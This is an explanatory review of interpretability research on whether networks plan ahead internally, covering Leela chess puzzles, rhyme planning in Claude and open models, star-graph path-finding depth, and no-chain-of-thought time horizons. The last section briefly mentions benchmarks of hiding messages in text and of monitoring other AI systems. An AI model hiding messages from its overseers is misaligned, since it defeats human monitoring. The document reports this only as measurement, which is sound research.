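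So Leela seems to build support for several moves in parallel and play the move with the most support. To call this search, we would need evidence, as with the Sokoban network, that Leela scores each line of moves by the position it leads to.

### Solutions that Leela finds and drops

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves, so their results could not show what happens when look-ahead and the final move disagree. Sandmann and colleagues studied such cases in the same network. They used the logit lens, which shows the move Leela would choose if its remaining layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the right move was the top choice in some middle layer but not Leela's final choice. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

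| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy for the third move | 79% | 90% |
| Median probability of the right move, next-to-last layer | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the right move, final layer | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Training search prefers the right move | 99.4% | 100.0% |

The gap in the final layer exists partly because the team sorted the puzzles by Leela's final choice. The other rows are more informative, and show that in the forgotten puzzles a probe can still usually read the third move of the solution, and patching that move's square still has an unusually large effect.

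The team tested whether look-ahead produces the solution that Leela later drops. They used forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the next-to-last layer still ranked the right move first. Cutting the single weight in the layer-12 head displaced the right move from first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut all the head's other weights. The information can travel by other routes, so 29.9 per cent is a lower bound, but the experiment directly ties the solution to look-ahead in only a minority of cases.

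The last row of the table shows that the failure is in the network and not in the search it was trained to imitate. When the team ran that search with its original training settings, the search preferred the right move in nearly every forgotten puzzle.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this forgetting to learned priors, general preferences that suit most positions but not these. The priors favour cautious play. About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of them Leela plays a quiet move instead of the solution. Its later layers increasingly favour moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers shifted the activations in layer 13 so that Leela gave those threats less weight, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

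This is causal evidence, but it doesn't isolate the override. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also let Leela solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before. The change seems to make Leela play more boldly in general, which helps in puzzles because they often require a sacrifice. Leela gained 519 puzzles with the change but failed 129 that it had solved before. The final layer also improves Leela's play overall. In a tournament between versions of Leela that stopped at different layers, the full network had a rating of 2,268 and the version without the last layer only 1,670.

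Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in one position, where the newer network had a checkmate in one move. It gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and ranked another move higher. When they switched off the feature that detects a pawn in front of the network's own king, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6 per cent. They think the network was giving too much weight to defence.

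These failures matter for predicting what a network will do from the mechanisms inside it. Look-ahead adds to the score of one move, but other parts of the network add to the scores of other moves, and the totals determine which move it plays. Someone who found the winning line in Leela's middle layers could therefore still be wrong about its move. Likewise, a wrong move doesn't show that the network failed to find the right one. To predict behaviour, a researcher would also need to know which other mechanisms compete with look-ahead, and how strongly.

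### From chess to text

Jenner and colleagues call their result an existence proof. It shows that look-ahead can arise in a network trained for another purpose, but they say it does not "allow immediate conclusions about LLMs" and that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Leela's search-based training is another reason for caution.

The closest parallel in language models is probably reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model writes several chains of thought and training makes the successful ones more likely. Sandmann and colleagues point out a difference that could make overrides harder to correct in language models. Leela's search can discover that a move is good even when the policy gives it a low probability, because it tries the move and passes the evaluation back up the tree. A language model that only samples complete chains depends on its existing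 preferences to produce a correct one. If those preferences keep it from ever sampling the right approach, training has no successful chain to reinforce.

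## Do language models choose later words before they reach them?

Unlike Leela's training, pretraining gives a language model no search results to imitate. It can still reward some preparation, because the model uses its activations at earlier positions when it predicts later tokens. If changing an earlier activation would improve the prediction of a later token, training adjusts the weights that produced that activation.

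### Preparation in a toy task and in ordinary text

By 2024 researchers knew that a probe could often predict later tokens from a language model's current activations. Wu, Morris and Levine considered two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), which they call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is useless for the next token but will help later. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

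To separate the two, they changed how training works. Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to the sum of

∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

over all pairs of positions with *i* ≤ *j*. Here ℓⱼ is the error at position *j*, and θᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position *i*. The terms with *i* < *j* reward a computation at one position for helping at a later one. "Myopic" training leaves those terms out, so the model can still read its earlier activations but never learns to prepare them for later use. The extra error of a myopic model, the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching is worth.

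In the toy task, a small transformer receives a random number *x*ₙ and a weighted coin flip *z*ₙ at each position, and has to output

*y*ₙ = *z*ₙ · [sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − *z*ₙ) · *x*ₙ

When *z*ₙ is 0, the answer is the current number. When it is 1, the model needs ten sines, each based on an earlier number. The model doesn't need the current number's sine yet, but may need it in the next ten positions. With only two layers, it does much better if it computes each sine as the number arrives than if it waits to compute all ten until it needs them.

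The transformer learned to do this with ordinary training. When *z*ₙ was 1 at 30 per cent of positions, its scaled error was 0.003. The myopic model's error was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary model prepared the sines even when *z*ₙ was 1 at only 1 per cent of positions, although each sine then had about a 90 per cent chance of never being used.

Wu and colleagues got a very different result on ordinary text, using networks with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design that they trained from scratch. The average prediction error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not look back at earlier tokens had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. Breadcrumbs can therefore explain most of what GPT-2 gains from its earlier activations.

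The gap grew with size in Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and was no longer negligible in the largest. But these models had already gone through ordinary pretraining before the myopic training began, so part of the gap may reflect how hard it is to unlearn preparation. The sequences were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room to prepare far ahead.

The toy task showed that a transformer can learn to prepare for later tokens, but it would have been a poor guide to how much GPT-2 does so. The task was designed so that the model could succeed only by preparing, and preparation is rarely so useful in ordinary text.

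Pre-caching also differs from latent planning because the value a model stores need not be a future output, as with the stored sine. A model that represents "accountant" in order to write "an" is improving its prediction of the next token, which even myopic training would reward. So we can't tell from a small myopia gap whether a model represents later words.

### A rhyme that Claude seems to choose at the line break

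A model could write the second line of a rhyming couplet in two ways. It could improvise, choosing words that make sense and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to see which it does. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

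The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model's computation with features that are easier to interpret. Theirs had 30 million features. They traced the word "rabbit" back to the features that had contributed to it. Features for the sound at the end of the first line had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The features for both words were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

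They then suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token of the prompt in turn, and it changed the final word only at the line break. The planned word also shaped the words before it. When the team suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison that had led up to "rabbit". This couplet shows both forward and backward planning. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new final word made Haiku end the line with that word 70 per cent of the time, even if it didn't rhyme.

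The 70 per cent measures how well Haiku follows a plan inserted by the researchers, not how often it makes its own. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the transcoder missed some or Haiku does not always plan. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the team tested every position in only one poem and did not report how strongly they steered. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because neither Haiku nor the transcoder is public. Having two candidate words at once resembles the first step of a search, but the experiment does not show Haiku comparing the lines they would lead to.

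Anthropic has since repeated the analysis on a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. At the line break of the carrot couplet, the description mentioned a rabbit several times. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Opus's activation at the line break. The edit worked about half the time. In one sample, Opus wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

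These descriptions can contain false details, so the steering is better evidence than the text. Some of the steered lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The experiment also used a single couplet, which has been public since 2025 and which Opus 4.6 may have seen in training. Still, the experiment is the closest thing to a direct measurement of rhyme planning in a frontier model, and it showed the same kind of plan in the same place.

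### Writing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for simpler cases in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models sentences that stop just before a short word whose form depends on a later one, such as "an" before "accountant". Other sentences test "is" and "are", as in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", or the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

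All five models wrote "a" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, but only the 14B model did as well with "an". The two smallest always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models came in between. In the counting task, the smaller models could find the answer but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog", so their failures were not due to an inability to work out the later word.

Inside the models, planning features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". When the team set the planning features to zero in cases a model had got right, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in cases a model had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features had no such effect. The probability of "a" barely changed in either test, probably because the models predict "a" by default and use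 the planning features only to override that default.

There are two simpler explanations to rule out. The models might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but this is much less plausible for "is 1", where the same mechanism appears. Alternatively, the "accountant" feature might happen to raise the score of "an" directly. To test this, the team froze all the other features, leaving only the direct effects. These were much weaker than the original effects, so the intermediate features matter.

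The Qwen models wrote couplets differently than Haiku did. The 14B model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, but it showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Towards the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending made the model attend to the end of the first line and copy features for the sound there. The copied features then led to the rhyme.

To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the sound features at the end of the first line and added ones from another couplet. With this steering, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without steering and asked the model to fill it in. If steering had led the model to choose earlier words that suited the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered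 lines. But while steered, it produced the new rhyme about equally often after both kinds of line. When they stopped steering, it went back to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time, even after lines it had written while steered towards the new one.

A small minority of couplets did contain more specific plans, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the team added features like this while models were continuing simple stories, the models often wrote the corresponding word, and the larger ones sometimes built a suitable phrase around it.

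Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning piecemeal. A model may learn to plan for one construction because the construction is common and planning for it reduces the training error, yet never learn to plan for another. The circuit for "an accountant" differs from the one for couplets. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, the same kernels extend a route anywhere on the board. If planning in language models is piecemeal, finding it in one task is only weak evidence that they plan in another.

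### Rhymes in other open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, drew a much stronger conclusion, that implicit planning is a "universal mechanism" present in models with as few as a billion parameters. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Instead of using a transcoder, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with one rhyme, such as "-ain", and subtracted the average for another, such as "-ick". They then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations at a single token near the end of a new first line.

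When steered towards a new rhyme at the last word of the line, most models used it about as often as they normally rhymed. The words before the rhyme changed too. Gemma 2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The test for backward planning removes the first line and the last word of the second, then has the model predict the missing word. Only the rest of the second line can indicate the rhyme. Every model recovered the intended sound more often than chance, and most did nearly as well on lines written under steering. Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than their untuned versions. This fits the idea that training after pretraining encourages planning, although the tuned models were also better at rhyming.

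Maar and colleagues found a similar effect when models answered questions. Steering at the question mark from "eye" towards "heart" made all 23 models write "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. But the two nouns in each pair always took different articles, so the averaged difference could carry information about the article as well as the noun. Hanna and Ameisen's features separate the two better.

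Ma and Rui investigated where in the text a model stores information about the upcoming rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted this word much better than a probe at the first token of the new line.

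To test whether the models use this information, the researchers paired first lines that ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched the activation at the line break from one into the other. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the best layer produced the other rhyme in 63 per cent of lines. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 48 to 78, because there were only five pairs. In every other model, patching the line break had almost no effect. Patching the last word of the first line worked in nearly all of them, so they seem to retrieve the rhyme from that word when they generate the rhyming word.

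Gemma-3-27B also relies on the last word, but only in its early layers. At around layer 30, patching that word stops changing the rhyme and patching the line break starts to change it. Five attention heads do most of the copying from the word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what those heads copied, 57 per cent of lines took the other rhyme, close to the 63 per cent when they replaced the whole activation.

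Jacopin tested four smaller open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and found no plan at the line break. Adding a feature for a word at the line break made Gemma 2 2B start the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but it did not redirect the rhyme. When Jacopin excluded every line that contained the word, 20 lines ended in the new rhyme without steering, and none did with steering. Across all lines, 38 ended in the new rhyme with steering and 21 without, but a line could count just by repeating the inserted word.

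These tests could have failed because Jacopin chose the wrong features. A further test, which required no choice of features, replaced Gemma 2 2B's entire activation at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a poem that differed only in the word to be rhymed. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced, a difference that could easily be chance. The test could have detected an effect as small as 1.4 per cent of lines. Jacopin reads this as limiting where the Haiku result applies, not as refuting it.

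An earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), claimed to reproduce Haiku's planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It described a pattern called prolepsis, in which a transformer commits to an answer early and no later layer corrects it. A July 2026 revision dropped the comparison with Haiku's line break. In the two small models, steering works at the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme, and has no effect at the line break.

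Steering a model immediately before a word can change that word even if the model hasn't planned it. Jacopin later found that even random features usually had their greatest influence at that position. This effect can't explain the Haiku result, where steering worked several words earlier. The evidence for the broader claim about early commitment comes from two small models, and the paper acknowledges that transformers in general may rarely reverse a strong prediction.

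### What the disagreement is about

The measurements agree more than the conclusions do. The table compares edits at the last word of the first line with edits at the line break. The percentages show how often the second line had the intended ending. For Ma and Rui's models, the percentages come from patching all layers at once.

| Model | Edit at the last word | Edit at the line break | Source |
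|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No effect in one poem | Changes the ending | Anthropic's 2025 experiment |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reported | About 50%, one poem | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2 9B | Works | Works slightly less well | Maar and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% | Ma and Rui |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% | Ma and Rui |

Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break has a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B. Two teams using different methods therefore picked out the same 27B model. Size alone cannot explain this, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than that model and Gemma 2 9B is much smaller. Nobody has yet explained what makes these Gemma models different.

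The main dispute is over what the effect at a line's last word means. Maar and colleagues treat it as evidence of forward planning, because activations there determine a word several tokens later. But the next line has to rhyme with that last word, so any model that rhymes has to use it, and changing how the model represents its sound is much like changing the prompt. The model may hold "-ight" as a requirement and choose between "night" and "light" only when it reaches the end of the next line.

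Ma and Rui's patching shows that Gemma-3-27B holds information about the rhyme at the line break, but that information could be only the rhyme's sound. Haiku's features stood for particular words, which is stronger evidence that it had chosen one. An outside team could check whether Gemma-3-27B also represents particular words, because its weights are public and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already trained their description tool on it. If the descriptions at the line break named particular words, and editing those names changed the words leading up to the rhyme, Gemma-3-27B would be doing much the same as Haiku.

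Backward planning is harder to explain as memory of the first line, but the two teams that measured it used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line when they asked for the missing word, so the model could take the original rhyme from that line, or the new one from the steering, regardless of the second line. This may have hidden some real preparation for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive, but a second line can pass even if only its last few words lead to the rhyme.

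Most of the planning may happen in those last few words. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that account for much of the steering's effect, and these usually influence word choice only towards the end of the line. The Qwen models that Hanna and Ameisen studied also retrieve the rhyme late, and sometimes prepare a short phrase for it. Both results are consistent with a model that starts the line freely and then guides its last phrase towards a suitable word.

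The teams also set different thresholds. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model writes "an" correctly without steering, while Maar and colleagues tested whether steering changes how often it does. A small model can fail the first test and pass the second. The strength of the steering also varies between models. When Jacopin repeated the steering method, the size of the averaged difference ranged from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying it by 1.5 in every model makes comparisons between them unreliable. When steering uses individual features, the result can depend heavily on which feature is chosen. In one of Jacopin's tests, replacing one feature with another raised the effect on a word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold, though the word remained unlikely.

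Calling planning "universal" therefore seems too strong, unless remembering which sound to match counts as planning. In many models, an upcoming word influences the word or short phrase before it, and this generally works better in larger models. The evidence that a model picks a particular word a whole line ahead comes from two Claude models, and the evidence for the newer one is a single couplet.

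### How far ahead in ordinary text?

Rhymes are unusually easy to plan for because the first line already restricts the last word of the second, and most text has no such constraint. When Ma and Rui trained probes on general text, the probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. This does not rule out less specific plans. Hanna and Ameisen cite work in which researchers decoded the topic of a coming paragraph from a model's activations, but did not show that the model used it.

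Results for written reasoning are similar. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict up to eight tokens ahead in a chain of thought. Accuracy generally declined with distance, especially on questions that depend on factual knowledge or understanding language. The probes remained accurate further ahead in tasks such as parity (whether a count is odd or even), where the written steps follow a regular pattern. Like the result for the model that counts in twos, this is weak evidence of planning.

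*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that the horizon was short for strings generated by a formal grammar and longer for path-finding. Activations contained information about correct branches that the model did not take. In models trained to predict the next token, they contained about 7.6 times as much information about these branches as about unrelated decoys when paths were short, but only 1.45 times as much when paths were long.

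*Before the Choice* (2026) gives three possible explanations for this result. The model may have computed where each branch leads, it may only represent how the environment is connected, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the alternative itself. More than one of these could be true of the same model. To test whether the model compares the branches when choosing, researchers would have to change its representation of one branch and see whether it then takes another.

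## How do small networks and frontier models compare on the same path-finding task?

Sokoban and rhyming couplets are different tasks, so path-finding in graphs allows a more direct comparison between networks. Researchers have given the same path-finding puzzle to a transformer with 1.6 million parameters and to some of OpenAI's large models. Each model had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

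### A puzzle without clues

A star graph has one central node, the source, with several branches of equal length leading out from it. The model receives the graph's edges in random order, the source, and a target at the end of one branch. It has to name the first node on the way to the target. Here is a star graph with three branches of three nodes, with random numbers as names:

- 4 – 7 – 2 – 9
- 4 – 1 – 8 – 5
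- 4 – 6 – 3 – 10

The model receives only the shuffled edges: 8 5, 4 6, 2 9, 1 8, 4 7, 3 10, 7 2, 4 1, 6 3. If the source is 4 and the target is 9, the answer is 7.

A model that knows only which nodes are next to the source can choose among 7, 1 and 6, and will be right a third of the time. It can't do better by comparing the three nodes, because each has two edges, their branches are the same length, and the names and the order of the edges are random. To do better, it has to connect the source to the target. The simplest way is to start at the target, 9, find 2 next to it, then 7 next to 2, and recognise 7 as a neighbour of the source.

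This example counts as three latent steps, one for each edge between source and target, although working backwards reaches the answer after two. With branches of only two nodes, the model could answer by naming the target's neighbour, so the comparison below starts at three.

### How next-token training can hide the problem

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the task to show that a model can fail to learn planning because of how it is trained. The model had to give the whole path, in this case 4, 7, 2, 9. In ordinary next-token training, the model sees the correct path so far and predicts the next node. When it has to predict 2, it has already seen 7, so it only needs to find the edge that leads on from 7. It can get 9 from 2 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic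 but was watching its trainer for cues.

The cheat doesn't work for the first node, because three edges lead out of the source. But once the model has learned to copy the rest of the path, those later nodes teach it nothing more, and the first node is the only one left to learn from. That is a poor teacher. Suppose that finding the first node takes *l* internal operations, that training could settle on any of *c* operations at each stage, and that a single mistake ruins the answer. A learner that gets no credit for partial success then has to search through about

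*c*ˡ

combinations. With ten possible operations, that means 1,000 combinations for three stages and 100,000 for five.

The experimental results fit this argument. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and a recurrent model called Mamba on up to 200,000 graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the right branch about as often as chance. They then replaced the first node of the correct path with a random neighbour of the source. In nearly all settings, the models followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

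The models could represent a solution, since even those trained from scratch learned the task when they wrote the path in reverse, from target to start. In another version, the model couldn't see the correct path during training and had to predict all of its nodes at once. This was usually too hard, but it worked on some of the easier graphs, where the model learned the nodes nearest the target first. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the same cheat emerging during training. The model memorised the training graphs, while its accuracy on the first node of new graphs stayed at chance.

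Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that something similar happens with novels. An author may have to settle a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it, but a model that sees the backstory in the text might learn to write a fitting resolution without learning to plan.

### How deep each model gets

In *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026), Xu, Jettkant and Ruis tested models of very different sizes on the task. They trained each model to output only the first node, which makes the Clever Hans cheat impossible. They also trained a separate copy for each combination of depth and number of branches, so no copy could learn an easy version first and build on it.

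Scores depend on the number of branches *k*, because guessing is right 1/*k* of the time. To make them comparable, the team converted accuracy into

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. They tested graphs with two, three, four, five and ten branches. A model reached a given depth if its skill on at least one of these was so high that guessing would match it less than once in 100,000 tries.

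| Model | Examples of the task per setting | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 in training | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 in fine-tuning | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 in fine-tuning | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 in fine-tuning | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 in fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 in fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 in the prompt | 7 |

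Qwen 2.5-7B has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer but solved no deeper graphs. It did handle more branches, solving three-step graphs with ten branches, where the small transformer failed to learn even which nodes were next to the source. Graph size does not explain the larger models' failures, since GPT-4o solved three-step graphs with ten branches (31 nodes) but not six-step graphs with two branches (13 nodes).

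The two studies don't really conflict, although Xu and colleagues present their small transformer's success at three steps as a correction to Bachmann and Nagarajan, who had reported complete failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest branches had four nodes beyond the source, and Xu and colleagues' small transformer also failed at four steps. The cheat was unavailable to that transformer, so the cheat can't be the only obstacle, and learning from the first node alone is hard enough to cause failure.

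A model can score above chance at a depth where it is far from reliable. In a test of 100 questions with ten branches, guessing gets about 10 right, and 26 correct answers are enough to count as above chance. The distinction matters little for the fine-tuned models, whose skill was nearly always close to 0 or 1, but it matters for GPT-5.4, whose average skill with examples in the prompt was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six.

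The test can also miss a modest ability. By this test, GPT-5.4 reached five steps without examples. At six steps, its skill was between 0.10 and 0.23 for each of the five numbers of branches, and none of these scores passed on its own. Taken together, though, they are far too high to come from guessing, so GPT-5.4 could evidently solve some six-step graphs without examples.

Giving each fine-tuned model's ceiling as a single number also makes it look sharper than it is. At five steps, Qwen 3-32B was nearly perfect with four or five branches and at chance with two, three or ten, while GPT-4o failed only with four branches. The number of branches can't explain this pattern, which looks more like luck in individual training runs. GPT-4o also had only 100 training examples per setting, and Xu and colleagues can't rule out that more examples would have raised its ceiling.

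### Discovering a strategy and executing it

A model might fail at six steps because it can't carry out a six-step strategy in one forward pass, or because it never learned one in training. Xu and colleagues call the second problem a failure of discovery, and several results suggest that it limits models more than the first does.

The clearest evidence comes from models tested on deeper graphs than they trained on. No model that the team fine-tuned on six-step graphs did better than guessing. Yet models fine-tuned on five-step graphs could solve some graphs of up to eight steps, according to the paper's abstract (its account of GPT-4o's results implies nine). These models could execute a strategy at depths where models could not learn it through training. They did worse as the graphs got deeper, so execution has a limit too.

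Xu and colleagues then taught the strategy directly by training models to write the path from the target back to the first node. The Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and were almost perfect even on 20-step paths. The small transformer also managed 20-step paths, except with ten branches. This shows that the task is easy once a model has learned the strategy, but the experiment changed two things at once. Training showed the models every intermediate node, and writing out the path gave them a new forward pass for each node.

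Another experiment removed the second advantage. Xu and colleagues first trained the small transformer to write the whole path, then gradually deleted nodes from the start of that path until the network had to give the answer at once. With two branches, it could then solve six-step graphs perfectly in a single forward pass, twice the depth it had reached without this training. With three, four or five branches, it still solved only three-step graphs, and with ten it failed even at those. They attribute this to the network's limited capacity.

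The distinction also helps to explain why Saparov and colleagues' small transformers, which were trained on a balanced mix of look-aheads up to 20, could search so much deeper. A network that can already search three steps ahead needs to find only one more operation to search four. In the example with ten possible operations, that leaves it ten options to try. A network that sees only hard graphs has to find all four operations at once, from 10,000 possible sequences.

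This is a plausible explanation, but the two studies differed in other ways. Saparov and colleagues used 883 million examples, whereas Xu and colleagues' small transformer saw the same 100,000 graphs up to 500 times. When it failed to find a strategy, it memorised those graphs, which it could not have done with a constant supply of new ones. Saparov and colleagues' networks could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Training Xu and colleagues' transformer on mixed depths, with everything else unchanged, would show how much of the difference in results the mixture explains.

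### Do large models learn it the same way?

The small transformer learned in two stages. It first learned to output any neighbour of the source, which raised its accuracy on new graphs to the guessing rate. In the second stage, accuracy stayed at that rate until it jumped to nearly perfect, or it never rose while the network memorised its training graphs. The fine-tuned Qwen models' training curves had the same two stages. The models always completed the first stage, and when they failed, they failed in the second.

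This resemblance is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. The task almost guarantees a plateau, because knowing the source's neighbours is the only partial knowledge that improves a model's score. Any model that learns to identify those neighbours before it finds the full strategy will plateau at 1/*k* for a while, whatever strategy it finds later.

Attention patterns give some idea of what the small transformer learned. Xu and colleagues measured how much of the final token's attention to edges went to the correct branch. Uniform attention would give 1/*k*. The share was well above that in networks that had solved graphs with three or more branches, and close to it in networks that had failed. With four or five branches, the successful networks' attention moved from the target in early layers back towards the source in later ones. This looks like the backward chaining that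 Brinkmann and colleagues found in a tree-searching transformer. With two branches, even the successful network's attention was uniform, so it may have used another method. Attention only shows where a network reads from, and the team did not alter it to test whether the answer would change.

The team did not examine attention in the large models, so the evidence about them comes from their mistakes on graphs deeper than the ones they trained on. In 95 per cent of its errors, Qwen 2.5-7B named a node on the correct branch other than the first one. This suggests that the model worked backwards from the target and stopped too soon. It had trained only on three-step graphs, so it may have learned to go back a fixed number of edges, which would not reach the first node on a longer branch. Such errors made up a smaller share of the mistakes of more capable models. Xu and colleagues suggest that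 those models learn several strategies at once. If so, the small transformer would be a worse guide to them.

Pretraining makes the comparison harder still. The small transformer was trained from scratch, but GPT-4o could already solve some four-step graphs before fine-tuning, so a hundred examples may have strengthened a method it already had rather than led it to discover one. The term "discovery" hardly applies to GPT-5.4, because the team could not fine-tune it and nobody outside OpenAI knows what related problems it saw in training. Its seven-step result shows what the tested version, released in March 2026, could execute.

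The small transformer's results correctly suggested that large models would have more trouble with depth than with breadth, but nobody could have used them to predict, even roughly, how many steps large models could handle.

### Tasks other than graphs

Path-finding is a tiny part of what a language model might do without writing out its reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and colleagues (2026) tested a broader range of skills. They ran 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. In every case, prompts and output restrictions kept the model from reasoning in text before it answered. Most of the work was done through Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and partner programmes.

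The researchers summarised each model by its 50 per cent time horizon, the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. They estimated it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate against the time people take. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 per cent interval from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. An earlier study of software tasks found a doubling time of 182 days for agents that can reason in text.

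Three minutes of human work can include time spent on things other than planning. Some of the questions test recall, which is quick for a model even when it is slow for a person. The team also lacked human times for some benchmarks, so they used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. As a check, they measured difficulty by how many reasoning tokens o3-mini needed to solve each question. By that measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the frontier horizon doubled every 437 days.

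OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then far exceeded the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a run on 37 of the benchmarks on 7 September 2026. The software interface recorded no hidden reasoning tokens, and Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks.

| Benchmark, accuracy without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups in a chain of up to ten links | 63% | 100% |
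| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (an arithmetic grid puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

The post estimates that Astra's time horizon is between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail every task in ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting two to 96 hours. The researchers added these because Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten real benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to fit a sensible curve. Without the imaginary benchmarks, the best-fitting horizon was two and a half hours, with no useful upper limit. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve half of any new tasks lasting two to four hours, and that the data show only that its horizon is longer than about eight minutes.

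A single horizon also hides how much Astra's performance varies between tasks. On the 16 benchmarks that each gave a usable horizon, Astra's horizons ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a test of monitoring other AI systems, with a median of two to three minutes. The table of accuracies is better evidence of progress, though the researchers told Astra, unlike the earlier models, to answer from immediate recall.

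### How much can happen between tokens?

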